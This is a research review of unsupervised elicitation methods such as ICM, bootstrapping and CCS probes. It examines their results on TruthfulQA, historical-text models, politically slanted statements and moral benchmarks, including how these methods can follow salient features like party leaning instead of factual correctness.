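The wording of the task therefore matters. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, that people still need to supply a task description or a set of principles, because ICM gives them only limited control over the resulting model. Many people have written about the standard "more helpful and harmless", and the model has to infer whose version to apply.

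Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chat assistants. They adapted the method to label production data, trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on those labels, and used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to score highly. In the 2025 version, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than one trained with human labels. In the revised version, which used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, the two were about equal on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, possibly because Anthropic's human labels were better for those subjects. The scores in this comparison came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's standard of a good response.

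### Which ingredients matter

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why ICM works. They tested simpler methods on the same datasets and measured how much each one closed the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with reference labels.

Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so most of the improvement must come from showing the model what the task looks like. They helped less on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for 16 correctly labelled examples.

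Two other methods, bootstrapping and consistency, closed most of the remaining gap. In bootstrapping, the researcher labels some examples with a zero-shot prompt, puts those labeled examples in a new prompt, uses that prompt to label more examples, and repeats. Consistency applies when a problem has several proposed solutions. The researcher marks the solution the model is most confident in as correct, along with any others that reach the same answer, and marks the rest as incorrect. Together, the two methods closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting. With fine-tuning, they closed 91–99% of the corresponding gap between the untrained model and one trained on reference labels.

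None of these simple methods directly maximizes mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues consider the most important part of ICM. In the online discussion of their paper, a researcher supervising follow-up experiments wrote that they had become more sceptical of mutual predictability's importance. The new results support that doubt but don't settle it, because bootstrapping chooses each label in light of earlier ones and so probably increases mutual predictability anyway.

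The random-label result is the most revealing about whose answers a method returns. If a prompt with no information about the answers achieves most of the accuracy, the model's answers are largely fixed before the search for coherence begins, and they depend more on the task's wording and the model's training than on the search.

On the gender task, for example, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with zero-shot prompting, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Prompting with many reference labels gave about 78%. The base model could therefore beat the human annotators without ICM, and searching for better labels could add only a few points. ICM deserves less credit as a result, but the main conclusion stands because a method that uses no labels still did much better than people.

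Some of the advantage ICM originally showed over zero-shot prompting may have come from a small flaw in the prompts. They ended with a space, which Llama models usually treat as the beginning of the next word. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance from Spain. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with zero-shot prompts and more with random-label prompts.

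Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that they had used the right settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems. However, one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code and a different model, and Mahbub and colleagues later used ICM successfully with models from three families. The method can evidently work, but it seems fragile.

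Stopping the search at its peak would not be fair, because finding the peak requires the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had a similar problem with their own search. In 100 runs on maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Part of that difference is luck, since picking the best of 40 noisy results inflates the score. Still, accuracy peaked about halfway through on average and was lower by the end.

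ICM also takes a lot of compute. Each step runs the model at least once for every example that already has a label, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the compute. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with ICM and a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

The close match with reference labels depended on small training sets. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on reference labels improved by roughly ten percentage points, but most of the simple label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at this size. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports limits to scaling when models learn from rewards based on their own outputs, though such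 rewards remained useful on small datasets.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of reference labels teaches the model something new, whereas a small set mostly brings out what it has already learned. Label-free methods can only do the latter. If the training text contains a consistent mistake, more unlabelled questions give the model no new evidence against it.

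## TruthfulQA: common misconceptions as a test

ICM's success on school maths problems doesn't show how it would label a popular mistake. TruthfulQA looks like a much better test because it is a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. ICM scored almost as high on it as training on the reference labels did. But this is weaker evidence that ICM finds the truth than it appears, partly because of how Wen and colleagues ran the test and partly because of the questions in the benchmark.

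### Questions that invite a false answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it. GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), but it made that error because it had not learned multiplication properly. Better training should fix the arithmetic but could make a model repeat the superstition more reliably.

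The researchers wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not filter.

TruthfulQA's true reference answers come from Wikipedia or another listed source, with common variations added. The false answers also draw on web searches for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories about each topic. The true answers to "Where is Walt Disney's body?" include that he was cremated and that his remains are in Glendale, California. The false ones include that his body is frozen and that it lies under a theme park ride. A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers accept it.

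The labels seem fairly reliable. After two outsiders worked through samples of the questions, Lin and colleagues estimated that people would disagree with their judgements on 2–6% of the questions.

### Why larger models did worse in 2021

In the best-known early result, larger models gave fewer true answers. The table gives results for four sizes of GPT-3, and for the largest model with two other prompts. An answer is informative if it addresses the question.

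| Size of GPT-3 | Prompt | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | Ordinary trivia | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | Ordinary trivia | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | Ordinary trivia | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | Ordinary trivia | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| 175 billion | Careful professor | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
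| 175 billion | Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% | 86.8% |

"I have no comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, so much of the smallest model's score came from vague or irrelevant answers. But answers that were both informative and false also became more common as the models grew, as we would expect if they were getting better at imitating people.

The filtering made the largest GPT-3 look worse than it was. On the 380 unfiltered questions, its average truth score was .284, slightly above the .258 of the next largest version but still below the .378 of the smallest. A different family of models showed the same trend, so filtering doesn't fully explain it. Larger models did better than smaller ones when Lin and colleagues changed a few words so that a question no longer touched on a myth, for instance by replacing fortune cookies with chocolate chip cookies. *Inverse Scaling*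 (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the TruthfulQA result as "unwanted imitation".

The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from three developers, whose largest versions were improving again, and Joshi and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which truthfulness first fell with size and then rose. A simple extrapolation in 2021 implied that OpenAI's InstructGPT would need 10²⁰ parameters to score 48% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, reached 92% on a true-false version after fine-tuning on about 2,500 labelled examples. The formats differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the model clearly has the information to reject most of these myths.

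### ICM's score

Wen and colleagues paired each question with one of its reference answers and asked whether the claim was true or false. They labelled 2,560 of these claims using different methods, fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on each set of labels, and tested each resulting model on 1,000 other claims. For CCS, they fitted a probe and reported the result from its best layer.

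| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference labels | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9% |
| CCS probe | 63.0% |

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did moderately worse than reference labels.

The natural interpretation is that ICM recovers truth rather than popular error. A method that returned what most people believe would label many of the myths true and score badly. ICM did not, and its labels were more useful than those of GPT-4o, a chat model trained on a great deal of human feedback. The weaker result with the smaller model also fits this interpretation, since a less capable model is presumably worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

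### A rule that gave away part of the answer

For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues describe ICM's logical rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". This description must be incomplete, because many questions, including the one about Walt Disney, have several true answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the rule relied on the reference labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their reference labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. The search therefore had information about which answers belonged together, but not about which group was true.

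The paper's example is the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" Four of the answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, are false. The first three are easy to label because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is harder because it is very large and isn't a capital (the right answer is presumably Istanbul). But the rule requires all four claims to have the same label, so if the model labels London false, it must also label Saint Petersburg false. The four claims also contradict one another, so a prompt that marks them all as true will be improbable under the model, which further pushes the search toward "false".

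To illustrate how much this could help, suppose a question has three true and three false answers, and the model labels each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. There are 64 ways to label six answers, but the rule allows only two of them. Choosing whichever of the two matches more of the model's separate labels, and picking at random when they tie, gives the right labels 84% of the time. That raises accuracy by 14 points without any new information about the subject.

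The rule applied only while ICM was labelling the training claims, so it didn't directly inflate accuracy on the test claims. But the answer key partly informed the training labels, so ICM's one-point gap from the reference labels is not a fair measure of what a label-free method can do. The comparisons with GPT-4o and CCS are also uneven, because GPT-4o labelled each claim separately and CCS only compares a claim with its own negation.

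Still, the leak probably doesn't account for most of the score. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues found that putting four examples with random labels in the prompt raised accuracy by about 13 points over zero-shot prompting. Each round of ordinary bootstrapping, which doesn't use the rule, then brought accuracy closer to that of prompting with reference labels.

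### Whether the model had seen the test

TruthfulQA has been online since 2021, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so the model may have read the questions together with their answers. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this because Meta has not released the training text, but they give several reasons for thinking it less of a worry:

- The base model scored only about 60% with zero-shot prompting, which seems low for a model that had memorised the answers.
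- They had turned the questions into true-false claims, so the format differed from the original.
- Other researchers had found signs of leaked benchmarks in Qwen models but not in Llama models.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" adds that ICM also worked on private data for training a chat assistant, which can't have been in the pretraining text. That is a good reply for the method in general, but it provides little evidence about TruthfulQA.

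The low zero-shot score is also weak evidence against memorisation. The 13 points that random labels added must reflect information that the zero-shot prompt had failed to bring out, and some of that could be memorised. A new format wouldn't stop a model from recognising a sentence it had seen before.

Even with the benchmark removed, the training text could still contain its sources. Lin and colleagues list Wikipedia's page of common misconceptions as their source for the question about cracking your knuckles. The web text used to train a base model very likely includes that page, or one of the many articles that repeat it.

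### Famous mistakes have famous corrections

A more basic limitation is that TruthfulQA can include only mistakes that someone has already identified, and many of these are well known because so many people have written about why they are wrong. A web search for "common misconceptions" about a topic mostly finds pages that debunk them.

The correct answer may even be the majority view among the most relevant pages. Someone who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will probably mention it in passing, while someone who writes out the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is usually about to say no. If most text that resembles a test question comes from writers of the second kind, a method could do well on TruthfulQA by returning the corpus majority view. This is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have counted the pages.

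In the bridge example, the encyclopedia writers correctly wrote that the bridge contains nails. TruthfulQA consists largely of cases like this. Its labels come from Wikipedia and similar sources, so a method that perfectly recovered the view of encyclopedia writers would score close to 100%, even on questions where the encyclopedia is wrong. The benchmark can therefore be used to distinguish folk belief from documented correction, but not documented belief from truth. The misconceptions in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* have the same limitation.

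Shrivastava and colleagues likewise see no strong reason to expect their own simple methods to draw superhuman knowledge out of a very powerful model, because the methods may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

### A prompt that calls up a careful author

A model can also get these questions right by imitating someone who is careful about facts. Lin and colleagues' professor prompt introduced a Professor Smith who researches each answer and avoids common myths. This prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's share of true answers, as the table above shows, but mostly because the model declined to answer more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The conspiracy theorist prompt had a clearer effect, cutting that share to 10.9%.

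Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn truthfulness in this way, by grouping reliable authors into a "truthful persona" that the models can recognise and imitate. They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, and found that a probe applied to the question alone could predict, somewhat better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful. This suggests that the model had already begun to infer what kind of author was writing.

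They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automatic judge, the share of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10%, and fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia didn't help. Training on the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality gives a model no information about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general.

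That could reflect a truthful persona or just a tendency to say "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. When they tested the same fine-tuned model on 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, true answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. ICM might have benefited from a similar pattern, because many of TruthfulQA's true answers have a recognisably sceptical tone, such as "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot". A model that marked every sceptical claim as true would score well.

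The persona account also suggests why ICM's search should settle on the factual key for this benchmark. The myths come from many unrelated groups. People who worry about broken mirrors needn't believe that first cousins can't marry in California, or that Walt Disney is frozen. Few authors hold all these beliefs, so accepting one myth only weakly predicts accepting another. But someone who writes about misconceptions will reject nearly all of them, so the sceptical labels predict one another very well. Debunkers therefore have what cultural consensus theory calls a shared answer key, which is mostly missing among believers.

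If this is right, ICM's success depends on a feature of the benchmark that many real disagreements lack. A religious movement, a political party or an outdated school of medicine has many related beliefs, so its false beliefs could predict one another as well as true statements do.

One of Joshi and colleagues' experiments with made-up arithmetic suggests that a model can work out both the true and the false answer, then output one depending on whether the simulated author is reliable. With either kind of author, probes on a small model could read off the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96% of the time.

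*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) casts some doubt on the idea that truth is just one more persona. It found that the direction in a model's activations for what a historical figure would have believed was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. But the researchers needed labels to find these directions, and a label-free method would have to choose between them without any.

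### Errors that the training text does not correct

A better test would use a coherent set of errors that the training text repeats but doesn't correct, and the researchers would need to know the right answers. These requirements conflict for a present-day model, because once researchers know about an error, someone has usually written about it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the errors into the training text themselves. Krestnikov did so with the small mathematical models described earlier and with Wikipedia. He made a false copy of each Wikipedia paragraph by replacing names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo, and trained models on an even mixture of true and false paragraphs. When he compared the two versions of new paragraphs, the models assigned a higher probability to the true one in only 46–49% of pairs. In the mathematical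 experiments, models with up to 3 billion parameters also assigned the higher probability to solutions from a single false rule about as often as to correct ones. When the false rule produced 60% of the training solutions, the model assigned its solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% of pairs when the rule produced 80% of the solutions.

This is the clearest evidence that training doesn't filter out a consistent error that nobody corrects. But Krestnikov measured which text the models gave a higher probability and didn't run a label-free method on them. His invented world is also tidier than real training data, where a false theory appears alongside millions of pages about related subjects, some of which may conflict with it.

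Retracted research could provide more natural errors, since a paper may have many citations and only one short retraction notice. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model that answered confidently without properly accounting for later corrections. One example can't show how common this is, and a researcher would have to check how often the corrections appear in the training text.

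### Models trained only on old text

Another way to remove the corrections is to train a model on text written before anyone made them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913.

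Such a model could have learned beliefs that later turned out to be wrong. In the 1920s, for example, biologists came to accept that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and researchers didn't show that the number is 46 until 1956. Talkie could have read the mistake but not the correction. We shouldn't expect any label-free method to find the right number, because the evidence didn't exist yet. It would be more useful to test whether the method returns 48 as confidently as it returns a fact, or gives some sign of doubt.

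Continental drift would be a different kind of test. By 1930, Alfred Wegener had argued for it from matching coastlines and fossils, and most geologists had rejected it. A method that labelled drift as true would have disagreed with most experts based on evidence available in the text. Even then, it might only have recovered the view of Wegener's supporters, so a researcher would need many such cases, including some where the minority was right and some where it was wrong.

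Luo and colleagues tested several of these models by measuring their surprise at events from different decades, which rose around each model's cut-off, as intended. They also asked the models to explain and date past events. But no study appears to have run CCS or ICM on a history-only model and compared the labels with beliefs of the period.

There are practical obstacles to doing so. These models are weak by current standards, as their scores on easy school science questions show:

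| Base model | Latest training text | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

A wrong label might therefore reflect ignorance rather than a belief of the time. To tell the difference, a researcher could include claims that people judged the same way then as they do now, and check that the model labels those correctly. The developers' list of models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also includes a modern version with the same design and amount of training computation. Running ICM on both versions would help show which errors came from the old text.

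Later knowledge can also get into the training data. Library catalogues sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed Luo and colleagues' filters. As a result, TypewriterLM produced correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such leaks affected under 1% of the later events tested, but a test of uncorrected errors would need to check each error for them separately.

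Even a perfect cut-off would leave open whose beliefs the model had learned. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, mostly American publications. Any consensus a label-free method found in the model would be that of published writers whose books the library kept, which may be quite different from what most people believed in 1913.

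## Political statements: when party leaning outweighs fact

Supporters of a political party share views on many subjects, unlike believers in TruthfulQA's assorted myths. Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on political statements and found that most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

### The statements and their two labels

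The statements come from LIAR, a dataset introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017). It contains 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. Republicans made 5,687 of them and Democrats 4,150, and many of the rest were posts on social media. For each statement, a PolitiFact editor chose one of six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and wrote a report explaining the evidence. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, received a "false" rating for saying that everybody would have lower rates and better care under the new health care law. Donald Trump received a "pants on fire" rating for saying that growth in gross domestic product is never below zero, when it had been below zero 42 times in 68 years.

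Canavan and colleagues used two labels for each statement, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning, presumably based on the speaker's party. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method can't get one right by following the other. Suppose that left-wing and right-wing statements are equally common, and that half of each are true:

| Labels that a method returns | Agreement with fact-checks | Agreement with leaning |
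|---|---|---|
| The fact-checkers' verdicts | 100% | 50% |
| "True" for every left-wing statement, "false" for the rest | 50% | 100% |
| "True" for true left-wing statements, "false" for false right-wing ones, guesses for the rest | 75% | 75% |

The method in the last row is 75% accurate, but its answers match party leaning as closely as they match the facts. A researcher needs both columns to see this.

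The fact-check labels are expert judgements. Wang read a random sample of the reports and mostly agreed with the editors, with a kappa of .82 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But he had read the editors' reasoning, so his agreement is not independent evidence. Some verdicts also depend on how strictly an editor reads a word, such as Pelosi's "everybody". A method that reproduced every label might only have recovered one newsroom's judgements. This matters more for interpreting a success than a failure, since no sensible standard of accuracy would mark statements true or false by party.

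### Changing the question barely changed the answer

The prompts for the two tasks were nearly identical. Each contained the statement and a claim about it, either that it was politically left-wing or that it was factually correct, and ended with "I think this claim is". The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had to answer without reasoning first.

| Method | How it chooses labels | Labelled data for fitting |
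|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" | None |
| Random few-shot prompt | Does the same after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapping | Does the same after examples that the model labelled in an earlier round | None |
| CCS | Fits a probe that is consistent and confident | None |
| Principal-component probe | Uses the direction in which contrast pairs differ most | None |
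| Easy-to-hard probe | Fits a probe to statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy task |
| CCS with easy labels | Combines the CCS loss with the loss on the easy task | Easy task |
| Ensembles | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes | None or easy task |

Every method agreed more closely with the party-leaning labels than with the fact-checks when the prompt was about leaning. All except the ensembles of principal-component probes still did so when the prompt was about factual correctness. The wording of the prompt was the only indication the label-free methods had of which labels the researchers wanted, and it did not reliably direct them to the fact-checks.

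The method's labels matched party more closely than they matched the fact-checks, though they did not necessarily match party perfectly. Some of the mismatch with the fact-checks may be due to ignorance. A small model from 2024 may lack the information to judge whether a politician was right about a state budget in 2011, and a stronger one would get more of the answers right. But ignorance doesn't explain why the labels matched party, because guesses would not have matched it either.

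Either of two processes could produce these same labels. A method might sort the statements by their most obvious feature regardless of the question, or the model might answer as a loyal partisan would, calling its own side's statements true.

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it was similarly accurate and needed much less compute. ICM might do better, but its scoring rule rewards mutual predictability, which gives some reason for doubt. Learning that Pelosi was wrong about health insurance hardly helps anyone predict whether Trump was wrong about economic growth. But if a labeller marks every Democrat's statement as true, a few labels are enough to predict all the others. As long as the model can recognise party from the statements, partisan labels should therefore be more mutually predictable than accurate ones.

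### How easily a model can recognise party

A related model's activations contain strong information about party. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied the chat version of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When prompted to name the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A linear probe trained on its activations did far better. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe would rank them correctly about 94% of the time, even though many of the tweets had no political content.

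A statement's wording reveals less about whether it is true than about the speaker's party. In Wang's original tests, the best system that used only a statement's text chose the correct rating 27.0% of the time from six options, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common rating. The comparison with Tam's probe is rough, because Wang's systems were much weaker and had six options. Still, a politician's vocabulary often reveals their party, while checking a claim about economic growth requires knowing the figures.

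Tam fitted her probe with party labels, so her result shows that party information is present but not that it is prominent enough for a label-free method to find. A simpler direction, from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, ranked only 71.5% of pairs correctly. The LIAR experiment is better evidence that party is prominent, since most methods there followed party without being given party labels.

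### Cues planted in arithmetic

To test salience in a more controlled setting, Canavan and colleagues returned to the school maths problems in GSM8K. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the task was to say which was more correct. They then attached a cue to one of the solutions at random.

| Cue | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor says that this solution's answer is right | Fell by more than 10 points |
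| The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient cue, and that tense does the least because it is barely salient. That may be right, but the only measure of salience here is the damage itself, so the explanation is close to circular.

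The professor's opinion also differs from the other cues, such as the future tense, because it is evidence about which solution is right. Suppose the model gives the correct solution a 70% chance of being right, and gives professors a 90% chance of being right about school maths. If the professor backs the wrong solution, the odds in favour of the correct one fall from 7/3 to 7/3 × 1/9, or about .26, which is a probability of 21%. Choosing the wrong solution would then be reasonable without the information that the researchers had picked the professor's answer at random.

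Relevance would help to explain the result on LIAR. Whether a writer calls a politician's claim true often depends on which side the writer is on, so information about party is useful for predicting such writing. But relevance can't be the whole explanation, because CCS also picked out the meaningless random words that Farquhar and colleagues added to film reviews, instead of the reviews' sentiment.

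### Confident answers to contested questions

Some political questions have no factual answer for a method to find. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with claims about values, such as that the law should treat gun ownership as part of personal liberty. Each claim was typical of either liberals or conservatives. For this experiment they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones, and scores in between for the political claims. Their measure was

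relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores of the maths solutions, P for those of the political claims, Var for the variance (how widely the scores spread) and μ for the average. To see how it works, suppose a method gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every incorrect one −1, with equal numbers of each:

| Scores for political claims | Relative confidence |
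|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half .5, half −.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 2 | 33% |

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. If the political and maths scores have the same average, this means that the political scores spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores. Some of these methods ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, so they were not just producing noise.

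A low score can have two causes, however. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Canavan and colleagues explain that some label-free methods had learned to separate maths from politics, as in the last row of the table. They accept that this partly results from mixing two such different kinds of text. Bootstrapping failed in a more worrying way, classifying all the liberal answers as correct, much as in the third row.

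A small lean in the training text could be enough to cause this. Suppose liberals wrote 60% of the relevant pages and conservatives wrote the rest, and each writer gives their own side's answer 90% of the time. Without any examples, the model gives the liberal answer with probability .6 × .9 + .4 × .1 = .58. That is close to the uncertainty the researchers wanted, but bootstrapping carries only plain "True" and "False" labels into the next prompt. Eight liberal labels make it almost certain that the writer is liberal, so the probability of the next liberal answer rises to .90, even though the labels add no new information about the question.

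Some evidence supports such a lean. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a study by Ceron and colleagues, who classified English training data and found that its political content was mostly left-leaning. This experiment used a base model, so human raters' preferences are an unlikely explanation. Bootstrapping may therefore have returned the majority view in the corpus or the view of liberal writers, which would be the same on these claims.

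In terms of cultural consensus theory, there are two answer keys here, and the method returns one without any sign that the other exists. Suppose 50 liberals and 50 conservatives had exactly opposite keys, and each person had a competence of .8 in their own side's key. After the correction for guessing, two people on the same side would have a match of .64, and two on opposite sides −.64. A single factor would explain all of this, so the eigenvalue ratio would look excellent, but consensus analysis would also show that half of the informants had negative values on that factor, which would warn of a second key. Bootstrapping can't give this warning because it has no list of informants to check.

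The methods also leave little room for an uncertain answer. The CCS loss penalises a probe for outputting 0.5, and the label-free prompts contain only the labels "True" and "False". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a third category, "neither", for statements where the model has too little knowledge to support either the statement or its negation. This would suit questions on which the model has no knowledge. Contested values are different because the training text contains plenty of support for both sides.

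Canavan and colleagues got the scores they wanted from a probe fitted with correct labels and a target of .5 for every political claim. But that probe could have produced those scores just by detecting that a claim was political and scoring it near .5.

### Ensembles and easy labels

One of two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was ensembling, since even if the most salient direction tracks party, another may track truth. Each probe's scale could run either way, so they added the probes one at a time, reversing any that agreed with the running total on half of the examples or fewer. This is a crude consensus analysis with probes as informants, except that every probe gets a weight of 1 or −1, regardless of its competence.

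The other remedy adds correct labels from the easy task of comparing numbers. These labels can help fit a probe, as in the table of methods, or weight the probes in an ensemble. The researchers' formula gives a probe that ranks the easy examples perfectly about 148 times the weight of one that does no better than chance.

On LIAR, ensembles of principal-component probes agreed more closely with the fact-checks than with party leaning, but ensembles of random probes did not. This may be because a random direction usually picks up a little of whatever pattern is strongest, so combining many random probes reinforces that pattern. Principal components are uncorrelated, so if party leaning lies mostly along one of them, the ensemble counts it only once.

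The ensembles' success on the political test did not carry over to Civil Comments, a dataset of readers' comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping, which had failed the political test, followed the comment's toxicity at least as closely as its sexual explicitness. The cluster normalisation developed by Laurito and colleagues also did not help when the researchers tried it against the professor's opinion.

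Without correct labels, a researcher with a new dataset would not know which of these methods to trust. Someone who suspected a party bias could compare each method's labels with the speakers' parties, which is easy on LIAR. Canavan and colleagues are more worried about salient features that people can't detect, for which no such check is available.

Easy labels have a further weakness, which better training data might not fix. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of truth classifier on the chat version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, using thousands of uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia. The classifiers were 94–99% accurate on new statements of the same kind. The researchers then applied them to 360 contested claims about subjects such as climate change and election integrity, with and without instructing the model to respond as a liberal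 Democrat or a conservative Republican.

When the model was not told to play a character, the linear probe gave the typical liberal claim an 86% probability of being true. This rose to 98% when the model was playing a liberal and fell well below 50% when it was playing a conservative. The evidence supports the liberal side on some of these claims, including the reality of climate change, so the 86% is not necessarily bias. But the evidence doesn't change with the character, so the shift must come from the character.

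The probe remained accurate on uncontroversial statements whichever character the model was playing. Liberals and conservatives agree about these statements, so a researcher can't use labels for them to tell whether the probe tracks the facts or one side's beliefs. To rule out one side's beliefs, the researcher would need correct answers to some questions that side gets wrong, and people are likely to dispute those answers.

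## Moral judgements: whose norms the labels match

Moral questions have no answer key that is independent of what people think, so a method's accuracy on them depends heavily on who wrote the key. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on moral judgements with four base models and got high scores. They concluded that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities, which ICM can bring out. Their results show only that base models can predict certain people's moral judgements very well, which is a weaker claim.

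### ICM on three moral benchmarks

The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Alizadeh and colleagues tested them on three sets of claims:

- Norm Bank is a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. They used a sample of 2,024.
- ETHICS contains over 130,000 examples. They took 1,024 from each of four parts: commonsense morality, deontology (duties and excuses), justice, and utilitarianism (which of two experiences is more pleasant).
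- The rights statements combine 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, giving 8,094 claims such as "homeless people have the right to own property".

On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. With zero-shot prompts, the smaller Llama had done little better than chance and the larger one had scored about 75%. The gains on ETHICS varied more:

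| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Zero-shot | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

On the rights statements, the base models failed to affirm a right in 11.97% of cases on average, and the chat models in 9.85%. ICM reduced the failure rate to 4.1%. It helped least with claims about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

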